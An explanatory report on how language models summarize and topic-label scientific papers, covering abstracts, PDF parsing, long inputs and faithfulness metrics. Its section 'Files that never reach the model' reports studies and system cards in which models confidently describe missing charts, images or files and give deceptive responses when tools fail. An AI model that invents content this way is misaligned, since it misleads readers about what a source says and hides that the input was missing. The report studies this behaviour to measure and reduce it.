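# Reliability of AI-generated summaries and topic labels for scientific papers

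## How models summarize and label papers, and what counts as an error

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Publishers, search services and researchers now use LLMs to write short summaries of scientific papers and to attach topic labels, which are words or phrases describing what a paper is about. Authors and librarians used to do this work. Readers often use the summaries and labels in place of the paper. Someone who skips a paper because of a misleading summary, or never finds it because its label is wrong, is unlikely to notice the mistake.

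Summaries of this kind now appear in ordinary scholarly search. Elsevier's Scopus AI answers a query by summarizing abstracts, and the summary may cite up to 20 papers, according to the company's help page *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)* (last updated July 2026). HeinOnline, which hosts law journals, shows AI summaries of single articles in its search results. Each is 200 to 300 words long and has fixed headings such as "Central Thesis". In literature reviews, services such as Elicit extract the details a reviewer wants from each paper and put them in columns. Labels are used more for large sets of papers. According to OpenAlex's *Keywords*, this open catalogue of research has keywords on 419 million works, and users can map a field by grouping any set of papers by keyword or following one keyword from year to year.

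### From the paper to the output

A service can easily get a paper's title and abstract. The full text, including the methods, results, discussion, tables and limitations, may be behind a paywall or in a PDF. Software has to extract the words from a PDF, and that step has its own problems. The text available to a service therefore varies by paper. According to Elicit's *Improve column results*, Elicit can search an entire paper when it has the PDF and only the abstract when it does not. It marks each paper with a label such as "Full text" or "Abstract only". In an undated email, Elicit told users that it now used the full text of 40% of the papers in an average report, up from 30%. The other 60% still contributed nothing beyond the abstract.

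The input scope is the part of a paper that the model receives, which may be the title, the abstract, selected passages or the full text. This can be a design choice. The US National Library of Medicine indexes biomedical articles by algorithm from the title and abstract alone, and its *How is MEDLINE® indexing accomplished?* mentions full text only as future work. The model's capacity can also limit the scope. Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a maximum number it can accept. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), a pilot study on eight yeast biotechnology papers, used abstracts because its input limit was 4,096 tokens and the rest of a full paper would have been cut off. That limit is low by current standards. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, puts the capacity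 of modern models at tens of thousands of tokens.

The text then goes into a prompt, which tells the model what to do. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) give a complete example in *LLM or Human?*. They extracted all the sections of machine learning papers from the PDFs, removed the original abstract, and pasted the rest below an instruction to summarize the paper into an abstract. The prompt told the model, a small open one called Llama 3.1 8B, to assume that it was the paper's author. It also included a professional society's guidelines for abstracts, which called for 150 to 200 words covering the objectives, results and main conclusions. The guidelines don't mention limitations, so a summary that omitted them would still have followed the instructions. In a parallel condition, the model received only the original abstract and was asked to rewrite it.

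Grounding means giving a model source text and requiring it to base its output on that text. Akpinar and colleagues supplied the source text, but their prompt did not explicitly forbid the model from using other information.

From here the model works one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text so far, and starts again. Each new word thus depends on the prompt and also on the words the model has already produced, which means that a wrong word early in a summary becomes part of the basis for the rest. The conversion from scores to probabilities is

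$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words, in which the model has to continue "So long and thanks for". At a temperature of 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four words are nearly even. A system that always took the likeliest token would give the same output every time, but the text tends to come out generic and repetitive, so most systems draw at random according to the probabilities. This is why the same paper and the same prompt can yield two different summaries, or two different labels.

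Labeling can use the same method. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) prompted models with the introduction and conclusion of an article on information systems and requested a comma-separated list of keywords. Variants of the test supplied only one of the two sections, added the title, or fixed the number of keywords. When the label has to come from a fixed list, a system can instead choose the permitted answer with the highest probability.

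### What the model brings with it

A model's output can draw on facts learned in training as well as on the supplied text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. It also picks up facts, because they make prediction easier. For example, a model that has stored who wrote *A Room of One's Own* can more easily complete a sentence about the book's author. These facts stay in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call them parametric knowledge. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) had several models write detailed summaries of well-known books without the text or internet access, so everything in the summaries had to come from training.

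Researchers disagree about whether models follow the supplied text or their learned knowledge when the two conflict. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often ignored text that contradicted what they had learned, and *Task Matters* (2025) also describes models as often favoring their own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of the five models tested followed the source at least 94% of the time when the prompt contained one source and nothing to prompt recall of the competing fact. This held even for the facts most firmly learned in training. The same paper cites earlier work in which text had too much influence. When an unrelated passage preceded a question that a model could normally answer, the model abandoned its answer in over 60%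 of cases.

Differences in experimental set-up probably explain much of this disagreement. *Task Matters* finds that tasks differ sharply in how far they rely on the supplied text, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that presenting the evidence coherently in the prompt makes a large difference. Summarizing one paper looks most like the single-source case, which is mildly reassuring. But these experiments mostly test direct contradictions, and a paper may also omit a topic. If an abstract doesn't mention side effects, nothing in it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model can draw on that training to write a plausible sentence about them. Elicit acknowledges this risk on its limitations page, where it says it has customized its models to report what a paper contains instead of what "the model expects to be true in general", and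 warns that they can still miss a paper's nuances.

### True, faithful, or only one of the two

A sentence in a summary is faithful to the degree that the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this distinction from earlier work on summarization, and notes that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, in which case faithfulness and factuality are the same.

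A made-up paper shows how they come apart. Suppose that its text runs as follows:

> Sixty night-shift nurses took either melatonin, a hormone of the pituitary gland, or a placebo for four weeks. Nurses on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average. A third of the nurses dropped out before the end.

If a paper mistakenly calls melatonin "a pituitary hormone", a summary that corrects this to "a pineal hormone" is true but unfaithful to the paper, while one that repeats the mistake is faithful but false. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of errors in summaries, counts "water is odorless" as an error if the passage states that water has a smell, even though it is common knowledge that water is odorless. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the answer gives the correct year, 1998.

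A correct statement still counts as an error if it isn't in the paper. The one about the pineal gland does little harm. But suppose the paper had found no effect of melatonin, and the summary reported a benefit because most of the literature does. The statement might well be true, but the reader would get the wrong idea of what this study found. Checking for faithfulness also doesn't catch mistakes in the paper itself, since a perfectly faithful summary repeats them. Elicit acknowledges that it summarizes the findings of a bad study just as it does those of a good one.

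Now suppose that a model turns the nurse study into this sentence: "Melatonin helps people fall asleep faster and has no side effects."

The part about side effects is an invented claim, a statement that the source does not support, because the paper has no information on side effects. "People" is an overgeneralization, which states a result more broadly than the source does, because the participants were sixty nurses who worked nights. The missing dropouts are an omission. A summary has to leave most things out, so a missing detail counts as an omission only if a reader needs it to judge the result. The reader needs this one because, if the nurses who quit were mainly those the pills did not help, the 12 minutes could largely reflect who stayed in the study. Faithfulness cannot be the only test because it does not catch omissions. The summary "Sixty nurses took part in a study" would be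 faithful, but its coverage, the share of the source's key points that it contains, would be close to zero.

The usual technical word for an invented claim is hallucination, but authors define it differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which distort information in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. In the nurse example, the pineal gland error would be intrinsic and the side effects error extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* keeps both words but defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the model's training data, so one paper's figure for "extrinsic hallucinations" may not be comparable with another's. *HalluLens* (2025) criticizes earlier classifications for mixing up hallucination with plain factual error.

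Whether a checker finds an error also depends on which text the summary is checked against. Suppose the dropouts appear only in the results section of the nurse study, and the model received only the abstract. Its summary omits the dropouts because the model was never given them. A checker who also has only the abstract will find no omission, but a checker with the full paper will. Conversely, a model with the full text may correctly report the dropouts, and a checker who has only the abstract will find no support for them. An error rate therefore means little unless we know which text the model had and which text the checker had.

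### When a label is wrong

An open-vocabulary label is a topic name that the model words freely, such as "melatonin" or "sleep in night-shift nurses" for the nurse study. A controlled-vocabulary label must come from a fixed, maintained list of permitted terms. The best-known list in medicine is Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which the National Library of Medicine uses to index journal articles for its MEDLINE database. The list does not have a term for everything, so indexing a paper sometimes requires combining terms. The National Library of Medicine's *Use of MeSH in Indexing* gives the example of jejunitis, an inflammation of part of the small intestine, which is indexed under both "Jejunal Diseases" and "Enteritis". Human indexers did this work for decades, but an algorithm has done most of it since 2022. The current version is a neural network that learned from millions of earlier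 records which terms are likely for a new one.

OpenAlex falls between the two kinds. A model writes keywords freely from a paper's title, abstract and venue, and OpenAlex then merges plurals, synonyms and spelling variants under one heading, so that "neanderthals" also covers "Neandertals". The list now has about 1.9 million keywords, and a keyword is added only when it describes at least 100 works. OpenAlex also has a fixed list of 4,516 topics, as its *Topics* describes. It derived these from clusters of papers that cite one another, had an LLM name each cluster, and uses a second model to assign up to three topics to each paper.

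A label is wrong when the paper is not about that subject. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, report that the library's algorithm gave the term "Malus", the botanical name for apple trees, to 135 of 1,705 records in which "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name. "Jet lag" would be a wrong label for the nurse study, even though it is correct for many papers on melatonin.

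A correct label can still be too broad, depending on the reader's purpose. "Medicine" would be correct for the nurse study but nearly useless to anyone searching for work on shift workers. Someone who wants to know how much of a university's output is chemistry, however, needs broad labels. OpenAlex's *Aboutness Overview* lists schemes that run from 4 domains through 26 fields and 252 subfields down to topics and keywords, and advises users to pick the level that suits their question. Labels from a controlled vocabulary can also be too broad. The National Library of Medicine notes that its algorithm generally supplies the most specific term available but may supply a broader one that occurs more often.

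Inconsistency is harder to see because each label can be good by itself. If the nurse study gets "shift work" and a near-identical study gets "night work", a search for either phrase misses one paper, and a count of papers per topic treats one subject as two. A model may also give the same paper different labels if it labels it twice. A controlled vocabulary prevents the split between synonyms, though the model may still assign different permitted terms to similar papers.

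Labels can also omit concepts. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026) lists overlooked concepts, imprecise terms and incorrect terms among librarians' concerns about automated indexing. If the nurse study were labeled "melatonin" and "sleep" but not "shift work", both labels would be correct, but an occupational health researcher filtering for shift work would miss the paper.

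## What the model reads: abstracts, extracted PDF text and long inputs

A summary can misrepresent a paper even when the model makes no mistake, because the text it received may differ from the paper. An abstract may state a result more firmly than the discussion does, or software may have lost a minus sign while extracting a table from a PDF.

### Abstracts

An abstract usually has 150 to 300 words, while the full paper has several thousand. Authors tend to use the abstract for the question, the design and the main result. They often leave out details that take space to explain, such as which patients they excluded or which analyses had null results.

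A result that makes it into the abstract may also sound more certain there than in the body of the paper. Thelwall (2026) tested this in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* using articles from eight MDPI journals, ranging from *Molecules* and *Electronics* to *Healthcare* and *Humanities*. MDPI offers its articles as XML, from which software can extract text with few errors. Thelwall gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to identify the main result. The prompt then asked for three scores, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong), for how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. After he dropped articles missing any of these scores, 14,149 remained.

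In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. It was sometimes strongest in the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and sometimes in the conclusions. Most of the differences were statistically significant. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. Thelwall warns that a model that relies on abstracts might state no false facts but still misrepresent how strong the evidence is, which he calls a "weak hallucination". He cites an earlier study of Spanish business journals that also found more hedging (words such as "might") in the discussion than in the conclusions.

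The study covers only one model and one publisher. Nearly 60% of the sampled articles dropped out, apparently because many had no separate discussion or conclusions section, and only 193 of 1,217 were left in the humanities journal. Thelwall plots the average scores without listing them, and with more than a thousand articles in each of the other seven journals, even a small gap can be statistically significant. No person checked the scores. Thelwall argues that this doesn't matter because the question is how a model would interpret the text, which seems fair for that limited purpose.

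A bigger problem is that the model had the whole article in its input when it scored each of the three sections, whereas a service that relies on abstracts would give it only the abstract. Thelwall also didn't have the model write summaries, so the study can't show whether the firmer wording ends up in them. Other researchers have directly tested whether models repeat the spin from abstracts in their summaries.

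If the pattern holds, giving a model the full text would only partly solve the problem. The model could still take its wording from the conclusions, where the claim is often as strong as in the abstract or stronger.

### Text extracted from PDFs

A service that wants the full text usually has to extract it from a PDF, a format meant for display and printing. In *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, Horn and Keuper (2025) point out that most PDFs lack even basic information about their logical structure. The file records where each character is on the page, but generally not which characters form a heading, a footnote or a table cell, so a program called a parser has to work that out.

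The parser first extracts the characters from the PDF. A PDF exported from a word processor has a text layer that software can copy, but a scan may be only a picture of the page. Simple tools such as pypdf only copy the text layer, so they may extract nothing from an old paper that was scanned. Other parsers recognize the characters in the image, which works for scans but can misread some characters.

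Next comes the order of the text. Horn and Keuper saw some parsers go through multi-column pages row by row, across the columns, instead of down one column and then the next. If the nurse study had its main result in the left column and its dropouts in the right, the output could look like this:

> Nurses on melatonin fell asleep A third of the nurses dropped 12 minutes sooner on average. out before the end.

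A good model can probably separate two sentences mixed together from adjacent columns, but a whole page is harder, especially if both columns are full of numbers. Footnotes cause a similar problem because a note's text can end up in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page.

If a PDF parser loses the position of a superscript, $10^6$ becomes 106. Horn and Keuper ran 21 parsers on 100 pages containing 2,052 formulas from Wikipedia, and a language model rated each extracted formula from 0 to 10. Average scores ranged from 5.70 for GROBID, a widely used parser for scientific papers, to 9.76 for Qwen3-VL, a large model that processes images as well as text. Some parsers left formulas out or merged several into one, and even those with high averages occasionally made severe errors. The pages were clean and computer-generated, so parsers may do worse on scans and older papers. GROBID's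 low score matters because S2ORC, a large research collection used to train language models, contains 8.1 million papers parsed from PDFs with it.

Tables are probably the greatest risk for a summary, because they hold many of the results and a number means little without its row and column headings. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026), by the developer of a tool for reading statistical tables, describes typical losses. The tool handled a set of example tables correctly in a Word file, but in a PDF made from the same file, merged cells in the header row caused errors in one of the tables. Extraction from the PDF also splits tables at page breaks and loses captions and footnotes, which often explain the numbers, for instance by stating that an asterisk marks a significant result.

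Very small parsing errors can reverse a finding. A second benchmark, *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026), illustrates the errors observed with a table that compares two methods with their baselines. The parser dropped a decimal point, turning 1.12 into 112, and a minus sign, turning −2.8 into 2.8. The lost minus sign makes a method that did worse than its baseline look better. The extracted table still has the correct accuracy figures behind that difference, 79.3% and 76.5%, so a careful reader could notice the contradiction, but a model asked for a three-sentence summary might miss it.

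How often parsers fail on tables depends heavily on the parser and the kind of paper. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) scored several parsers from 0 to 1 on how well they found tables and reproduced their structure and text. One test set, PubTables, contains tables from biomedical articles. The other comes from arXiv, a repository of preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science.

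| Parser | PubTables | arXiv tables |
|---|---|---|
| Docling | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grobid | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| PyMuPDF | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| PDFPlumber | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Camelot | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Much of the shortfall comes from failing to locate the tables in the first place. On the arXiv set, Docling scored 0.90 for locating tables, Grobid scored 0.43, and the other three tools scored lower than Grobid.

These scores are based on TEDS, which counts the edits needed to turn the extracted table into the original, so they don't show what share of the numbers is wrong. Horn and Keuper had people rate 518 extracted tables and found that TEDS correlated only moderately with their ratings (0.68, compared with 0.93 for an LLM judge). Harmless formatting differences lower a parser's TEDS score, while a lost minus sign barely changes it. The table above is therefore more useful for choosing a parser than for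 estimating how many errors will reach a summary.

Plain extracted text leaves out figures, except for their captions and perhaps some stray labels. A service can include the figures by sending page images to a model that accepts them.

### Truncation, chunks and retrieved passages

Even a perfectly extracted paper may be longer than the model or the service allows. The simplest solution is truncation, or cutting off whatever doesn't fit. The cut usually falls at the end, where most papers have their discussion, limitations and conclusions. Under the yeast pilot study's input limit, a 6,000-word paper would have lost roughly half its text. Current models have room for a whole paper, so truncation now matters mainly for theses, long supplements and batches of papers, or where a service limits the input to save money.

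A service can also split the paper into chunks, summarize each one and merge the results. This covers the whole paper, but a chunk may contain a result without the sentence that qualifies it, and each merge can drop or distort something. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared this method with giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the whole text at once. Merging gave less faithful summaries on all five collections of long documents they tested, two of which were made up of scientific papers.

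A variant in which the model kept one running summary and updated it with each new section also did worse. The model tended either to stick with its summary of the first section or to concentrate on the last section. The researchers did not tune their prompts much, so a better-designed version might do better. Still, these results give no reason to split a paper that fits into the input whole.

A retrieval system divides the text into passages, scores each by its similarity to the user's question, and sends the model only the best matches. This is efficient when the answer is in one place. But if someone asks whether melatonin helps night-shift nurses sleep, the system may leave out the sentence about dropouts because it resembles the question less than the sentence about falling asleep 12 minutes sooner does. The passages sent to the model may then contain no more about the dropouts than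 the abstract does, even though the service had the full text.

### Position in a long input

A model given a whole paper may still handle some parts less reliably than others. Earlier researchers had found that models often neglect information in the middle of a long input, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Wan and colleagues asked whether summaries are also less faithful to the middle.

For scientific papers, the researchers used 100 from arXiv and 100 from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, each divided into five sections. Six models wrote the summaries, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers needed to measure faithfulness separately from coverage. If they checked a whole summary against each section, a summary with one accurate sentence about each of the five would look only 20% faithful. So they compared every sentence of the summary with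 every section using MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement. They assigned each sentence to the section that supported it best and kept that score.

On both sets of papers, summaries were generally more faithful to the first and last sections than to those in between, a roughly U-shaped pattern. Summaries from Mistral's models departed somewhat from this pattern by leaning more toward the beginning, especially on arXiv papers. In another test, the researchers started with one section and added the others one at a time. Faithfulness fell as the input grew and then recovered. They suggest this happens because the models shift their focus to the end once the text is long enough.

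It is less clear that position is the cause. In a paper, the middle is also where the methods and results are, with most of the numbers and technical detail, and these may be harder to summarize wherever they stand. Wan and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this. They reordered the sections so that the most important ones, judged by their similarity to a reference summary, came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o summarize each version. If position were the main problem, important material in the middle should have given the worst summaries. For single papers it gave the best ones, though the differences were small:

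| Material | Original order | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiXScience (several scientific texts at once) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |

The expected penalty did appear when the input was several separate documents (last row). Position bias therefore looks like a bigger concern for a literature review that feeds a model many abstracts than for a summary of one paper.

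MiniCheck is also a weak measure. When Wan and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgments, its balanced accuracy (where guessing scores 50%) was 84.8% on PubMed summaries but only 62.3% on arXiv summaries. The U-shape is therefore better supported for PubMed papers than for arXiv papers.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. When given 100 documents at a time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced summaries that were more faithful to the middle of the input than to the ends, the reverse of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The size of the drop in faithfulness to the middle in these models is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model will summarize a paper.

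### Files that never reach the model

Sometimes the model receives none of the document's text. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to the AI model Claude, lists several ways this can happen: an upload fails, a scanned PDF has no text layer, or a link leads to a login page. The model may still write a summary, based on the file name, the request and what it learned in training. As evidence, the essay cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model gave confident answers about missing material 86.7% of the time.

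The figure comes from *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's August 2025 announcement of the model. OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. The o3 model still answered confidently in 86.7% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 9%. The test is weak evidence about how models handle missing PDFs, but it closely resembles a more common situation, in which a parser has stripped out the figures and a user asks about one of them.

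Later models have not all kept that improvement. In the system card published with GPT-5.2 (December 2025), OpenAI reported tests on CharXiv with the images removed. When the prompt imposed a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time, against 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the model prioritizing the format instruction over reporting that it couldn't answer. Strict formats can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% with looser format requirements. Services that extract details from papers into columns often impose strict formats, so they should probably give the model an explicit way to report that something is missing.

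Another test in the same system card more closely resembles what happens when a paper fails to download. OpenAI asked questions that required web browsing and made every call to the browsing tool return an error. GPT-5.2 gave a deceptive response 9.1% of the time and GPT-5.1 9.4%. These rates are lower than in the test with missing charts, which suggests that an explicit error message helps, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

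Other companies' models have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-5's rate in this study is far above the 9% that OpenAI reported, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the questions and the prompt.

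*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. The training data always pair questions with the right images, so a model sees no examples of responses that point out a missing image. It therefore answers as if it had been given the image that the question makes most likely. Images also tend to be collected because they are noteworthy, which biases the guess. Asadi and colleagues found such a bias when they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images. It named diseases far more often than it called the image normal. Invented summaries of missing papers may similarly lean toward positive findings, since published papers mostly report those, but this is a guess because the experiments used images.

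For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that lacked some necessary context. Some mentioned an attachment that wasn't there, which resembles a request to summarize a missing paper. An honest model should ask for the file. Mythos Preview invented content less often than the earlier Claude models tested, which included Opus 4.6. Anthropic had selected the prompts because Opus 4.6 tended to fail on them, so the comparison exaggerates how often Opus 4.6 fails in ordinary use. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to invent inputs.

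A model can write a largely correct summary of a famous paper from memory, so checking one or two facts is not enough to tell whether it had the file. Similarly, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on standard image tests without the images, because they could often answer using the wording of the questions and general knowledge. A better check is to ask for a detail that can't be guessed from the title, such as the number of participants who dropped out, and then look it up in the paper.

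## How faithfulness and omission are measured

Checking one detail of a summary against the paper can reveal that the model never had the file. To measure the summary's accuracy, a checker has to compare every statement in it with the paper, then search separately for what it left out.

### Checking claim by claim

A person or a program splits the summary into atomic claims, finds the source passages relevant to each one, and judges whether those passages support the claim, contradict it, or don't address it.

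The sentence "Melatonin helps people fall asleep faster and has no side effects", about the made-up nurse study, contains two claims. The claim about side effects does not appear in the paper. If the summary added that every nurse finished the study, the paper would contradict it, since a third dropped out. The claim about falling asleep is harder to judge because the paper supports it only for night-shift nurses, not for people in general, so whether it passes depends on how strict the checker is. Researchers who study overgeneralization code such claims separately.

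Splitting a sentence into separate facts can remove the context needed to check them. For example, nobody can check "They fell asleep 12 minutes sooner" without knowing who "they" are and what the comparison is. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built a pipeline that splits AI-written answers to medical questions into facts and restores this context. GPT-5.1 breaks each sentence into facts and replaces words such as "they" with what they refer to. A smaller model then fills in missing conditions and removes irrelevant or repeated facts. Two doctors reviewed 469 facts from the pipeline and judged 96.4% of them faithful to the original sentence.

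Cheaper models do worse at this step, mainly because they miss claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark that turns peer reviews into checkable claims, compared several models using F1, a score that falls when a model misses claims or adds spurious ones. GPT-5 mini scored 0.915 and the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 0.707. The researchers still used Qwen3-4B, partly because of cost. If a summary checker also uses a less accurate model to save money, some invented claims will never reach the judging step.

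Scientific sentences also often mix a finding with an explanation. A results table can show that a method came first without showing why. *SciLens* (2026), which checks claims against tables and other evidence, therefore separates the central parts of a claim from the background. Central parts include values and the direction of a comparison, while background includes proposed mechanisms. The system looks for the central parts in the table's cells. The background doesn't need support from the evidence, but the evidence must not contradict it.

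### Faithfulness and coverage as numbers

Once every claim has a verdict, faithfulness is a simple fraction:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

Coverage starts from a list of the source's key points:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{key points present in the summary}}{\text{all key points in the source}}$$

Suppose a longer summary of the nurse study contains eight claims, and the paper supports all but the one about side effects. The summary's faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875. If the paper has ten key points and the summary includes four, its coverage is 4/10, or 0.4, so the summary is mostly accurate but omits more than half of the key points.

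Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, tested models on both measures with data from 157 races, which have a complete record of the relevant facts. Grok 4.3 had the highest share of claims supported by the source of any leading model tested, at 89%, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts. It came last when Santillana combined the two figures into an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of faithfulness and coverage, which is low if either is low. The nurse summary's F1 would be 0.55.

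Published scores also differ in what they count. *FineSurE* (2024) measures the share of faithful sentences rather than claims. If the nurse summary had its eight claims in three sentences, the one unsupported claim would make a whole sentence count as unfaithful, and the score would fall to 0.67. Jung and colleagues multiply the share of supported claims by one minus the share of contradicted claims. The nurse summary would still score 0.875 under this formula if the paper neither supports nor contradicts the eighth claim, but 0.77 if the paper contradicts it.

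Measuring coverage requires someone to decide which points are key. In *UniSumEval* (2024), several LLMs propose key facts, and people keep those that are significant, correct and relevant to the source. The coverage formula then gives every point the same weight, so failing to mention that participants dropped out lowers the score by the same amount as leaving out the length of the study. Readers therefore need the list of missing points as well as the score to find the important omissions.

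### Word overlap, entailment and questions

Expert checking is expensive. For *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, Fang, Dai and Karimi (2024) paid two doctors for about 110 hours of work to annotate 1,445 sentences. Most studies therefore rely at least partly on automatic metrics.

The oldest metrics count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. If the reference text is "Nurses on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner," a summary that ends in "later" instead of "sooner" matches seven of the eight words but reverses the finding. "Melatonin cut the time nurses took to drift off by 12 minutes" is correct but matches only four. BERTScore, a newer metric, compares numerical representations of words, so synonyms count as partial matches.

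The yeast pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, used similarity to a reference text, in wording and meaning, as a proxy for hallucination. Similarity in wording is weak evidence. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries, including summaries of long scientific papers. ROUGE and similar word-overlap metrics correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the ratings.

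Another family of methods uses textual entailment. An entailment model estimates the probability that one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *SummaC* (2021) compares the summary with the source one sentence at a time, because these models work best on single sentences. Its better version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on a collection of six earlier datasets.

Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, extract atomic claims first. For each claim $c$ and source sentence $s$, their program computes

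$$\text{score}(s, c) = P(s \text{ entails } c) - P(s \text{ contradicts } c)$$

and keeps the highest score across all the sentences. If even the best match is below 0.8, the program also tries passages of five sentences and the whole document. This step alone raised balanced accuracy by 10 points, which makes sense because the evidence for a claim is often spread over several sentences. FENICE averaged 72.7% on news summaries and 66.2% on summaries of stories, which were much longer. Scirè and colleagues didn't test it on scientific papers.

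Question-answering metrics such as QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. For the nurse study, one question might be "How many minutes sooner did nurses on melatonin fall asleep?" If the summary's answer is 20 and the paper's is 12, the metric has found an error. Fang and colleagues suspect that these metrics do poorly in biomedicine because their questions are more often about people and places than about diseases and species.

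Many programs that score summaries can't take in a whole paper. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) works around this by finding the three sentences in the paper most similar to each summary sentence and adding the sentences on either side of each one. It then scores the summary sentence against each of the three excerpts using BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to write the sentence after reading the excerpt. It keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages these to get the summary's overall score.

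Bishop and colleagues compared several metrics with expert judgments of how faithful the summaries were. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a metric ranks the summaries exactly as the experts do and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Metric | PubMed, experts saw excerpts | arXiv, experts saw excerpts | PubMed, experts had whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
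| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| QuestEval | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The 0.61 probably overstates how well LongDocFACTScore performs. For each summary sentence, the experts saw only two excerpts, which a program had chosen by similarity, much as the metric does, so both could miss the same evidence. When experts had the whole article, LongDocFACTScore barely beat ROUGE-2. That set has only 40 summaries, and its experts agreed with one another less, so the drop may have other causes too. Still, the 0.29 from that set is the better guide to how the metric compares with someone who has the whole paper.

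### LLM judges

An LLM judge can carry out every step of claim checking with ordinary prompts. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, tested this early on at Elicit. Their method splits a summary into claims and has a model estimate the probability that the source supports each one. Multiplying these gives the probability that the whole summary is correct:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}$$

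If a summary makes eight claims, each 95% likely to be correct, and errors in different claims are independent, the summary has a 66% chance of being free of errors. On HaluEval, a test set that pairs each document with one good summary and one containing a subtle error, the method was 76.2% accurate with GPT-4.

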